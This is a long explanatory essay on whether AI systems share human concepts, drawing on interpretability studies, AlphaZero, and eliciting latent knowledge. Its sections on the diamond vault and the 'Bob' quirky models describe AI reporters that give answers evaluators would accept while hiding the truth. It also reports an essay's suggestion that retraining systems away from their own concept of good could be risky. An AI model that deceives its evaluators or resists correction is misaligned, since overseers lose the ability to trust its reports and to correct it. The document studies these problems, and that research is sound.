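Networks match people most closely when sorting familiar objects into everyday categories. The match is weaker for the basis of the sorting, and it can fail completely when someone makes changes that people can't see. A deeper match would require a network to respond to changes as people do. Researchers could test this by starting with sets of three pictures on which a person and a network agree, then altering one property at a time, such as an object's colour, shape or background. If the network's answers had the same basis as the person's, the same alterations would change both, and alterations that the person couldn't see would change neither.

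The choice of objects also limits what the existing tests can show. Every object in THINGS has an ordinary English name, so the tests start from divisions that people have already made. They can show that a network lacks one of our concepts, but they are unlikely to reveal a concept that the network has and we don't. They also leave out concepts such as "promise" and "fairness", which nobody can photograph. Researchers would need to test these differently, for example by asking people and models to judge many cases in which it is unclear whether someone has made a promise.

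## Can equal performance hide different inner workings?

The elephant-shaped network does not show how often ordinary training produces networks that perform equally well but work differently. Researchers have looked for such differences in networks small enough to analyze completely.

### Two ways to add on a clock

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1 o'clock. Mathematicians call this *modular addition*. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do it on a clock face with 59 numbers. Many of the networks learned to represent the numbers as points on a circle, but they used the circle in two ways. The difference is easier to follow on a clock face with 12 numbers.

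Let each number $a$ be the point on the unit circle at an angle of $30a$ degrees. Then 10 is at 300°, the point (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90°, the point (0, 1).

A network that uses the *clock* method adds the angles. The total is 390°, or one full turn and 30°, so the answer is 1. The network has only the coordinates of the points, so it adds the angles by multiplying coordinates:

$$\cos(\alpha+\beta)=\cos\alpha\cos\beta-\sin\alpha\sin\beta=0.5\times 0-(-0.87)\times 1=0.87,$$

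$$\sin(\alpha+\beta)=\sin\alpha\cos\beta+\cos\alpha\sin\beta=(-0.87)\times 0+0.5\times 1=0.5.$$

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, where 1 sits.

A network that uses the *pizza* method averages the two points instead. This gives (0.25, 0.07), a point inside the circle at 15°. Every other pair that adds to 1, such as 5 and 8, has its midpoint on the same line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the parts of the disc nearest to that line form two opposite slices, as in a pizza. The network only has to find which slices the midpoint is in. It can do this without multiplying, because $|\cos t|-|\sin t|$ is roughly $\cos 2t$, which doubles the line's 15° to the answer's 30°.

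With either method, the network gives each possible answer $c$ a score and picks the highest. If $w$ is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores are

$$Q_{\text{clock}}=\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big),\qquad Q_{\text{pizza}}=\Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big).$$

The extra factor in the pizza score shrinks as the two numbers get further apart on the dial:

| Sum | Clock, right answer | Clock, next best | Pizza, right answer | Pizza, next best |
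|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 + 1 = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 3 + 9 = 12 | 1 | 0.87 | 0 | 0 |

3 and 9 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. Every line passes through the centre, so the pizza method can't determine an answer. Real networks solve this problem by using several circles that put the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues limited a pizza network to one of its six circles, it got 33% of the sums right, compared with 100% when it used all six.

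### What decides which method a network learns

Transformers have a mechanism called *attention*, in which the input determines how much weight each item gets. This lets them multiply one input by another, as the clock method requires. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention from zero to normal. Networks with strong attention mostly learned the clock method, and those with weak attention mostly learned the pizza method. Wider networks needed stronger attention before they mostly learned the clock method, probably because extra width helps the ordinary layers more than attention. All the networks trained on the same sums, and the ones the researchers compared got every test sum right.

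Many networks used neither method in a clean form. Only about a third of the single-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in neat circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not explain how those networks add.

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. Each group of units narrows the answer to a set of roughly evenly spaced numbers, and together the groups leave only one. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) concludes that networks trained on this task tend to end up with the same arrangement of output scores. These findings are compatible with those of Zhong and colleagues, since two networks can share a strategy and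 still carry it out with different operations. Whether two networks have the same mechanism therefore depends partly on how detailed the comparison is.

### What varies from one training run to the next

Even networks with the same design can differ because training starts from random weights. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) studies this with a family of tasks that includes modular addition. In one task, the network receives two ways of shuffling five objects and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

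They found that a network turns each shuffle $a$ into a matrix $\rho(a)$, a square table of numbers. It multiplies the two matrices, which gives the matrix for the combined shuffle:

$$\rho(a)\,\rho(b)=\rho(ab).$$

It then picks the shuffle whose matrix fits the result best. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method amounts to adding angles.

All the networks that the researchers examined, across seven tasks and two designs, used this method. However, they differed in which matrices they used. For shuffles of five objects, there are six basic sets of matrices that a network can use. In 50 training runs that differed only in their random start, most networks used two sets, some used more, and one set never appeared. The order in which networks learned the sets also varied.

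Chughtai and colleagues call this *weak universality*, meaning that networks share general principles but implement them in somewhat arbitrary ways. Someone who had analyzed one network would know what kind of method to look for in the next, but not which matrices it used.

The result fits poorly with the idea that a preference for simplicity makes networks agree. Chughtai and colleagues expected networks to learn the smallest matrices that could solve the task, but the networks often learned larger ones. The researchers acknowledge that matrix size may be the wrong measure of simplicity for a network.

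### Two networks that draw the same skull

The networks in these examples had different inner workings, but their methods were still orderly. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues suspect that ordinary training often produces much messier inner workings.

Researchers have studied tiny networks that each draw a single picture. Such a network receives the position of a pixel and returns its colour, so the finished picture shows everything the network can do. Each internal unit also has a value at every pixel, and researchers can display those values as a picture to see how the network builds up its drawing.

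One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. They picked their favourites from a set of 15, and the site made slightly altered copies of the networks behind them. Visitors followed whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull. Kumar and colleagues then took the same layout of units, gave it random weights and trained it to copy the skull. They used *gradient descent*, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights to reduce the error, and the trained network produced a skull that looks identical to the first.

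In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the network trained by gradient descent, nothing is symmetrical until the final layer.

The researchers also changed one weight at a time to see how the picture changed. In the evolved network, one weight controlled how wide the mouth opened and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the skull stayed much the same. In the trained network, changing any weight distorted the skull in meaningless ways. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it draws the two sides of the face by separate means, and *entangled*, because features that should be independent affect one another.

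They think the order of learning explains much of the difference. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th steps, long before any of them looked like a skull, so later changes built on that symmetry. Gradient descent instead fitted its network to the finished picture from the start.

The researchers found the same contrast when they looked at combinations of units and when they changed many weights at once in random directions. They ran these tests to address the possible objection that the trained network does have tidy features, but spread across many units.

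The comparison also favours the evolved network because of how it was selected. Picbreeder made every new picture by altering weights, and visitors kept the alterations they liked, so a network was more likely to have descendants if altering its weights changed the picture in sensible ways. The network trained by gradient descent was under no such pressure, since its score depended only on copying one picture. The difference between the networks is still real, but this suggests that the pressures during learning helped cause it, as well as the order of learning.

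The main limitation is scale. The paper analyses three pictures, and training a network on only one skull does little to make it learn that skulls in general are symmetrical. Kumar and colleagues ask whether training on trillions of skulls would produce a single rule or just more fragments, but they don't know the answer.

The following evidence about language models is indirect. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. It may have learned a single procedure for adding, or it may have separate procedures that now cover more cases, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. In 2025, GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but failed to replace chosen words in a sentence. That may be a sign of a fractured representation, but replacing words in a sentence is also harder because the result may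 be ungrammatical.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested a larger network by giving it new tasks. They took their inspiration from the history of astronomy. Johannes Kepler could predict where planets would be because he knew that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a law of gravity that also applies to much else:

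$$F=G\,\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2},$$

where $F$ is the force between two bodies, $m_1$ and $m_2$ are their masses, $r$ is the distance between them and $G$ is a constant.

The researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position in simulated sequences of planetary positions. They used ten million sequences, each from a different solar system. In solar systems the model had never encountered, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that a planet stays where it was.

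If the network had learned something like Newton's law, it should have needed only a little further training to predict the force on a planet. Vafa and colleagues gave it the true forces at 1% of the points on the orbits of our own solar system, but it predicted the forces at the remaining points poorly. A simple program given the same examples, along with the true masses, positions and velocities, did well.

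They then trained the network on forces from thousands of simulated solar systems and used a computer search to find a formula that described its predictions. They repeated the search on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them like Newton's. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$. The search found Newton's law every time for the comparison program.

The researchers also trained networks on moves from the board game Othello. These networks nearly always proposed legal moves, but when they learned new tasks, they tended to treat two different boards as the same if the same moves were legal on both. That grouping is enough to propose legal moves, but it loses information that other tasks need. Learning Othello moves first still helped a lot. After further training, a transformer that had done so identified which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75%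 for one trained from scratch.

One objection to the orbit study is that the network couldn't have inferred the planets' masses from their positions, because a light planet follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass. But in the test on our solar system, the researchers had rescaled the forces so that the planets' masses didn't matter. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, which visibly affect each other's motion, and the formula was still wrong.

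Vafa and colleagues also acknowledge that their test is limited because it needs a theory to compare the network with. A network that failed to match Newton's law could still have a good theory of another kind. For example, a network that represented orbits as ellipses, as Kepler did, would predict positions very well without using forces.

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate symbol, so the network began training with no information about which intervals were close together. The reply reports that three simple inductive biases, including treating nearby positions as similar, are enough for a transformer to learn a Newtonian model. The transformer learns a model based on forces when it has only a short record of past positions, and a model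 like Kepler's, based on the shape of the whole orbit, when it has a long one. Transformers can therefore learn Newtonian mechanics from orbits, but accurate predictions don't show that a particular transformer has learned it.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, the models received the orbits and the force at ten of the 450 points, and had to supply the force at the others. Most of the results were poor, even though the models had learned from text that covers gravity. But the instructions didn't say that the numbers were forces, and five solar systems are too few to show much about language models in general.

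### Features that language models share

Nobody can yet explain a large language model as completely as a network that does clock arithmetic. Researchers can, however, use sparse autoencoders to identify its features and check whether other models have the same ones. They usually train a separate autoencoder for each model, but *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) describes a single autoencoder that works for several. An adapter for each model first translates that model's internal states into a common form.

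The shared autoencoder learned 32,768 features from Llama, Qwen3, SmolLM2 and Falcon3. Those features accounted for about 86% of the variation in the four models' translated states and 89% of the variation in OLMo, which the autoencoder had not learned from. Replacing a model's internal states with versions rebuilt from the shared features preserved 94% to 99% as much of its performance as using features learned for that model alone.

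This is good evidence that separately trained language models have many features in common. But the adapters may create some of the agreement, because they are designed to make different models' states fit a common form. An average over all states can also hide features that only one model has.

A *crosscoder*, a tool described in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), is better suited to finding features that only one of two models has. It learns one set of features for both models but uses separate weights to rebuild each model's internal states. A feature with large weights for one model and near-zero weights for the other belongs only to the first.

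Theory also gives a reason to expect some shared structure. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports a 2024 theorem about language models that give exactly the same probabilities to the same outputs. Under certain conditions, if a concept corresponds to a direction in the internal states of one such model, it does so in all of them. This is compatible with the elephant-shaped network, because the change that produced the elephant altered the distances between items, but any concept that corresponded to a direction before the change still corresponded to one afterward. Real models never match each other exactly, so the theorem describes an ideal case.

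Networks with the same features can still use different methods. Clock and pizza networks both represent numbers as points on circles and differ only in how they then use those points. Similarly, two language models could have the same features for numbers but do addition in different ways.

### When hidden differences matter

A dial with 59 numbers has only 3,481 possible addition problems, so a network can be tested on all of them. If a clock network and a pizza network both answer every problem correctly and nobody alters them, it makes no practical difference which one people use. Hidden differences matter when no test can cover every case, or when a network has to learn something new.

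In the orbit study, whether the network had anything like Newton's law didn't matter for predicting positions, but it did matter once the network had to learn a new task, reporting forces. Similarly, the Othello networks that grouped positions more closely according to the actual board generally learned new tasks about the board better.

Unfamiliar cases can also reveal differences that ordinary ones hide, as the red circle did for the colour learner and the shape learner. A network with one procedure for adding can apply it to things it has never had to count, such as planets, while a network with separate procedures for stationery and poultry may be unable to add planets at all. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the problem in causal terms: two representations can be equivalent for all observations but imply different results if someone intervenes.

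Differences that rarely matter in ordinary use can also matter a great deal when someone searches hard for the best result. Suppose an AI system rates bridge designs, and one in a million designs is unsafe but gets far too high a rating. A test on 1,000 random designs has a 99.9% chance of missing the flaw. But if another program searches ten million designs for the highest rating, about ten will be unsafe designs with inflated ratings, and the program will probably choose one. A second rating system could catch the mistake if its flaws were in different places, but not if it had learned the same flawed features.

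## Understanding and trusting a system with unfamiliar concepts

People who work with an AI system may want to understand its concepts, translate what it knows into human terms, or just rely on it. A chess player who studies a strong program wants to learn the ideas behind its moves. The owner of an automated vault may not care about the system's ideas, but wants a true answer about whether the diamond is still inside. A customs officer with a sniffer dog doesn't need to understand the dog's concepts or translate what it knows, as long as the dog is usually right. Unfamiliar concepts cause a different difficulty in each case.

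### Looking for new concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without training on human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, nevertheless found many strong correspondences between human chess concepts and AlphaZero's internal states. But AlphaZero plays better than any person, so it may also have concepts that no person has. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such concepts and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

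AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. In any position, the search produces a line of play that AlphaZero prefers and others that it rejects. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's internal list of numbers after $t$ moves of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ the list after $t$ moves of a rejected one. The researchers look for a list of weights $v$ such that

$$v\cdot z_t^+\;\ge\; v\cdot z_t^-\quad\text{for every } t.$$

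The weights give each position a score, which must be at least as high all along the preferred line as along the rejected one. The method favours weights that are mostly zero, so that each concept uses few of the network's numbers. Suppose the lists had only three numbers, and the preferred line went through (2, 5, 1) and (4, 6, 0) while the rejected one went through (3, 1, 2) and (4, 2, 1). A positive weight on the second number alone would be enough, because that number is higher throughout the preferred line. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, the preferred line must instead score no higher than the rejected one.

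This produces a great many candidates, and most are either familiar or useful in only one position. Schut and colleagues used two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the same move as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of those positions and tested it on the rest, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
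- **Novelty.** They kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its weights more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from games between people. This removed 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than two candidates in a hundred passed both filters.

The researchers also compared how much the network's states vary when it processes positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games. In one late layer, the states for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 independent directions, while those for the same number of positions from human games spanned 7,857. The positions themselves were no more varied in AlphaZero's games. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something that human games lack. However, the network had trained on its own games, so its states might vary more on positions of that kind whether or not they involve new concepts.

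### Four grandmasters

The pupils were four of the world's best chess players, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik. Each first tried puzzles that illustrated three or four of the concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. They received no names or descriptions for the concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

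| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| **All four** | **13 of 52 (25%)** | **24 of 51 (47%)** |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper reports a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which seems too small. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.3. Even with the larger error, luck probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

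It is less clear that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that studying AlphaZero's solutions may simply have prompted them to look for stranger moves, though players at this level do so anyway. The new puzzles may also have been easier than the earlier ones. When the researchers taught a network, they could compare lessons on a concept with lessons on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They had no such comparison for the grandmasters, and it would have been hard to arrange with four people. The researchers call the result a proof of concept.

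One example shows what kind of knowledge this is. In a position from early in a game, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, tempting Black to chase it away with a pawn, and then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. Black's pawn move weakens the shelter around the king. In one continuation, White can now give up the queen, usually counted as nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six, and still have the better position. The same sacrifice loses without that pawn move. In another puzzle on the same concept, White opens the position by pushing a pawn in front of its own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on the concept before studying AlphaZero's solutions and two of the four afterwards.

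Chess players already know each of these ideas. They have long used bishops to provoke weaknesses, and queen sacrifices are rare but famous. The combination seemed new, as did its use in positions where a player following human principles would do something else. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear what the two puzzles have in common for AlphaZero. The grandmaster may therefore have learned a concept that neither the grandmaster nor the researchers could define. The researchers add that describing a new concept in words would make it resemble old ones, because words carry existing ideas, and that a truly new concept may need a new term.

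*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, also describes a failure with a concept that involved gaining space while a pawn or more behind. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a first puzzle but rejected its move in a later one, because the opponent could reply by holding on to the extra material. AlphaZero rated the rook that made this reply as badly placed. The researchers suspect that people and AlphaZero often have the same concepts but give them different priorities, with people putting more weight on material and king safety.

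They conjecture that these priorities come from different circumstances. People have limited time and energy and play opponents who make mistakes, so it makes sense for them to simplify a winning position or complicate a drawn one. AlphaZero trained against an opponent as strong as itself, with no reward for winning quickly. This fits the view that concepts depend on the pressures a learner faces. Playing by the same rules of chess was not enough to remove the difference between AlphaZero and human players.

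The study supports the claim that some alien concepts stop being alien once someone learns them, but it can't show how many do. The method finds only concepts stored as directions, and the filters kept those that a network could learn from examples. Concepts that nobody could learn would probably have been filtered out before any grandmaster saw them.

### The diamond in the vault

Learning a system's concepts takes time, and a person who needs an answer quickly may settle for a translation. In *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Cotra and Xu explain why even that is difficult. They imagine a vault, full of sensors and machinery, that protects a diamond. A network called the *predictor* receives a camera's footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that will follow. A search program tries many sequences and chooses one whose predicted video looks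 good to people.

Some sequences look good because they keep the diamond safe. Others look good even though a thief swaps the diamond for a fake, or something covers the camera with a picture of a diamond. The predictor gets the video right in these cases too, so its internal states presumably encode the swap or the picture in some form. People would reject these sequences if they had that information.

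The obvious remedy is to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers can train it on simple scenarios in which people are sure of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in complicated ones. At least two reporters would do perfectly in training:

- The **direct translator** works out from the predictor's states where the diamond is, and puts that into human terms.
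- The **human simulator** works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that answer.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the video | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first two rows can appear in training with reliable labels. The third row plays the same role as the red circle did for the colour learner and the shape learner. It also matters most, because a search for plans that look good to people will tend to find such cases if they exist. If the labellers make mistakes, training will favour the human simulator over the direct translator, because only the simulator reproduces those mistakes.

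Extra cameras help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them. A good enough plan might fool every camera, and they think it unwise to keep adding sensors in a contest with one's own security system. They also want a method that works even in the worst case, so they reject any method with even one plausible way to fail. Someone who only wants a method that usually works could be less strict.

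One reason to hope that training will produce the direct translator is that the predictor already represents what is going on, so translating its states may be the simplest way to answer questions. How simple that is depends on the predictor's concepts. Suppose it records what occupies each point in space, while people think in terms of "in the vault", "in the thief's bag" and "out of the country". The reporter then only has to find the diamond's position and check which description fits. But if the predictor's concepts have no short translation into ours, the direct translator has to be very complicated. The human simulator is also complicated, because it needs a model of how people draw conclusions from video, but it doesn't have to translate the predictor's concepts. So the less the predictor's concepts resemble ours, the less reason there is to hope that a preference for simplicity will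 produce honest answers.

### What feedback can't guarantee

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalize this worry as a theorem in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an agent *honest* if it accurately reports its own beliefs. Their simplest example is a program that receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind, and answers questions about the weather. If someone asks whether the sun was shining, the developers can't score the answer against the facts because they have no measurement of sunshine, even though the program may be able to infer sunshine from the other measurements.

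A person may lack the answer even when nothing is hidden from them. In another of their examples, a drone sends its operator the raw points from a laser scanner. The operator has the same data as the drone but can't interpret it, while the drone's software can use it to infer the shapes and distances of the objects around the drone.

The theorem states that no training method that uses feedback and depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback during training is correct. This is because, much as in the vault, an agent that works out which answer the evaluators would mark as correct gets full marks wherever the evaluators are right, so feedback on its answers doesn't favour an honest agent over it.

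The theorem rules out only certainty. It doesn't give the probability of a dishonest result, and the inductive biases of real networks might make most results honest. It also applies only to methods that judge an agent by its behavior, so it doesn't rule out methods that examine the agent's internals.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, researchers trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question, and to answer normally otherwise. They then tried to recover what the models knew using probes, simple formulas that read an answer from a model's internal states. This usually worked regardless of what the model wrote, especially in the middle layers. The result is encouraging because it means a model can still represent the true answer internally when it gives a false one.

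However, the experimenters could check the probes against answers they already knew. Their best probe was trained on labelled examples, and in a real vault the labels would again come from cases that people can judge. A probe trained on those cases might pick up a state that encodes what people would believe, just as the reporter might. Probes also look only for answers to questions that people have thought to ask.

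A language model can describe its own reasoning, but researchers may still need a probe or a reporter. The description can include only what the model can put into words, and most of its words come from people, who had their own distinctions in mind. A state could guide the model's answers without appearing in its account of them. What the model does write about its reasoning may also be hard to follow.

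### When a translation has to exist

Natural latents could help because they guarantee that a translation exists. The diamond's presence seems a good candidate for a natural latent. Suppose that a camera and a scale under the pedestal each reveal whether the diamond is there, and that nothing else connects their readings. If the owner and the predictor agree on how likely every combination of readings is, then by the theorem, anything the predictor uses to explain the connection must determine whether the diamond is there. Wentworth and Lorell therefore suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for parts of the world that have natural latents and attach words to those.

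In the vault, though, the guarantee fails in the cases that matter. A faked video no longer reveals whether the diamond is there, so the two instruments carry only approximately the same information. Suppose the diamond is gone half the time, the scale is always right, and the camera shows a diamond that isn't there in one case in a thousand. Someone who sees only the video then has, on average, about 0.01 bits of uncertainty about the diamond. The theorem for approximate cases allows the predictor's latent to leave up to 0.02 bits. The video itself is a latent within this limit, since the two readings are trivially independent given the video. A translator that relied on the video would be right 99.9% of the time, but it would be wrong whenever someone faked the video.

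Another problem is that the theorem requires both sides to make the same predictions, while people want a translation mainly because the system can predict things they can't. The theorem can still apply to the observations for which both sides make the same predictions, but it gives no assurance about the others.

Many concepts may also have no natural latent, as with two towns whose weather usually but not always matches. One can easily name two places to measure a gas's temperature separately, but it is much harder to name two places to check separately whether a contract is fair. So natural latents are most likely to help with physical questions, such as where the diamond is, and less likely to help with questions about fairness or harm.

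### Relying on a track record

People often rely on things they can't explain. Sailors steered by the compass long before anyone understood the Earth's magnetism, and dog handlers trust a dog's nose without knowing how the dog sorts smells. Their trust is based on a record of success, and people could trust an AI system for the same reason, whatever concepts it uses.

Such a record can be strong evidence. If a system fails in a fraction $p$ of cases, the chance that it gets $n$ independent cases right in a row is $(1-p)^n$. A system that fails once in a thousand cases would have only about a 5% chance of getting 3,000 right in a row. After such a run, we can be fairly confident that the true failure rate is below one in a thousand.

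A system's past record is a good guide to its future performance only if future cases resemble past ones. Suppose a program reads medical scans correctly except those from one make of machine, which has so far produced one scan in 10,000. There is a 74% chance that none of the first 3,000 scans come from that make, so the program will probably have a perfect record after reading them. If a hospital then buys the program and uses that make of machine for half its scans, the program will fail half the time.

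Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s, was very good at tapping out the answers to sums with his hoof, and his owner believed that he could calculate. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching for small movements that people unknowingly made when he reached the right number. When the questioner didn't know the answer, Hans usually got it wrong. His earlier successes could be explained either by calculation or by watching people's movements, because the questioners had known the answers.

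People usually judge familiar instruments and animals by some understanding of them as well as by their track record. A mercury thermometer may work perfectly for years in London, but anyone who knows that mercury freezes at about −39°C won't take it to the South Pole. A handler can see when a dog is tired or distracted, because dogs and people are alike in these respects. An AI system with foreign concepts offers fewer such clues. The network that predicted orbits extremely well did badly with forces, and nothing in its orbit predictions had indicated that it would.

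A system's record is also weak evidence of how it will handle cases chosen for the response they will produce, because these are not a random sample of the kind of cases in the record. An attacker who alters a picture to fool a classifier chooses such a case on purpose, and the search program in the vault would do so as a side effect of looking for plans that people approve of.

The practical response is to trust a system only under conditions where it has a track record, and to extend those conditions gradually. Operators can also test whether an input resembles earlier ones, though the test depends on someone's idea of similarity. Some claims about hidden things can be checked later. Friedl and colleagues mention Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846, Johann Galle found it within about a degree of its predicted position. A system that made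 many such claims and proved right would earn a track record on the questions for which people need it. But nobody will ever be able to check every answer, and a human simulator would also pass any test whose result people could foresee.

### Content fixed from outside

We can't say that a system was right unless we know what its outputs are about. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021) that we can know this without understanding the system's concepts. They discuss an imaginary program, SmartCredit, that gives a loan applicant called Lucie a poor credit rating. Nobody can explain the network's inner states, which may not correspond to income, debt or anything else a banker would recognise. The question is whether its output still means that Lucie is a bad risk.

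Cappelen and Dever think that an AI system's outputs can have meaning. They rely on *externalism*, the view that facts outside a speaker's head help determine what the speaker's words mean. Hilary Putnam, a founder of this view, said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He still meant elms when he said "elm", because experts in his community could tell the difference. According to Saul Kripke, a name refers to a person because a chain of use leads back to when someone gave the person that name, even if the speaker's beliefs about them are mostly false. If human words can get their meaning this way, an AI system's outputs might get theirs from how people built, trained and used the system. Philosophers developed these theories for human speakers, so Cappelen and Dever propose removing the parts that apply only to people before applying the theories to machines.

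If externalists are right, a system can have wholly unfamiliar inner workings and still make claims about familiar things. In the vault example, engineers built the reporter to answer questions about the diamond, and people use it that way. On this view, the human simulator's "yes" can therefore be a false statement about the diamond rather than a true one about what people believe, which justifies calling it a mistake.

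But it does nothing to prevent the mistake. Someone can know that a credit rating is about the risk of default without knowing whether the rating is correct or which applicants the program will misjudge. External facts may also leave the content unsettled. The reporter's training history fits "the diamond is there" and "people would think the diamond is there" equally well, so an externalist has to give weight to the engineers' intentions or to later use. Someone who thinks that only a system's inner organisation can give its states content will reject both. And even if external facts settle what an output means, the states that lead to it may still be alien. People can therefore use Cappelen and Dever's argument to interpret a system's outputs, but not to learn its concepts.

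### Is "good" a concept that learners share?

If people let AI systems make important decisions, it matters a great deal whether those systems share our moral concepts. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* discusses this using the example of Claude Opus 3, a language model Anthropic released in 2024. Some people who have talked with it at length believe training gave it a fairly general concept of good. They may be right, but that concept could be one that a very wide range of learners would arrive at, or only those with similar data, designs and training.

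If the concept is widely shared, a capable system that learns from human data should learn something close to it, and handing decisions over to the system is more likely to go well. The essay adds that it might then be risky *not* to hand them over, or for people to retrain the systems away from goodness and towards their own narrower aims. If learners share the concept only within a narrow range, a system may agree with us about nearly every case we test and then disagree when its decisions have serious consequences. The author doesn't know which possibility is true, and worries that people lack the concepts to tell them apart.

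Evolution gives one reason to expect some concepts to be widely shared. A commenter on the essay points out that human moral instincts look like adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated people who have to cooperate. Any creatures in that situation might develop similar ideas about fairness and keeping promises, and human cultures do seem to share some of them. But by the same argument, intelligent insects that lived in colonies of close relatives might have quite different ideas, and the argument may not extend to a language model, which has never lived in a group.

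Another commenter replies that instincts and concepts are different. People are neither wholly selfish nor wholly altruistic, yet they have the concepts of egoism and altruism. A system could therefore have the concept of good without the history that gave people their moral feelings. This seems right, and it makes the convergence of moral concepts easier to believe but less reassuring, since a system can have the concept of good without being motivated by it.

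One defender of natural abstractions doubts that different kinds of learner would converge on "good", but allows that it may still be a natural concept for a system that has to predict people. Language models are such systems. They can hardly predict what people write about a betrayal without representing, in some form, that people disapprove of it. But this requires only a concept of what people *call* good.

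An observer would probably have to represent pain, freedom and friendship to predict human behaviour. But cultures and individuals disagree about how much freedom people should give up for safety, so there may be no single answer for learners to converge on. A system could represent everything people care about and still weigh those things in a way that nobody would accept, much as AlphaZero combined familiar chess ideas with unfamiliar priorities.

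The essay's main reason for caution is that agreement on ordinary cases can break down under strong optimisation. Even without an attacker, a search for the picture that a standard classifier rates as most apple-like ends in something that people don't see as an apple. Some made-up numbers show how the same could happen with "good". Suppose that people rate plans by their kindness $k$, from 0 to 10, while a model's rating is

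$$k+0.01\,w,$$

where $w$ is the number of warm words in the plan's description. Ordinary descriptions contain at most ten such words, so the two ratings never differ by more than 0.1, and no ordinary test would reveal a problem. But a program that searches for the highest rating could add 10,000 warm words and gain 100 points, ten times what the kindest possible plan could earn. The essay therefore worries about further training by reinforcement learning, which pushes a system towards whatever scores highest.

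Researchers could also test whether a model shares the human concept of goodness by searching for the situations and actions it rates as best, then asking people from several cultures to judge them. If even people who had no part in the model's training found them plainly good, that would be evidence that the concept is robustly shared. If they were bizarre, the model's agreement with people on ordinary cases would have been shallow. However, the model may have learned what people approve of, in which case it would pass the test even where people are wrong. Someone can eventually open the vault to check for the diamond, but there is no comparable way to check a moral judgment.
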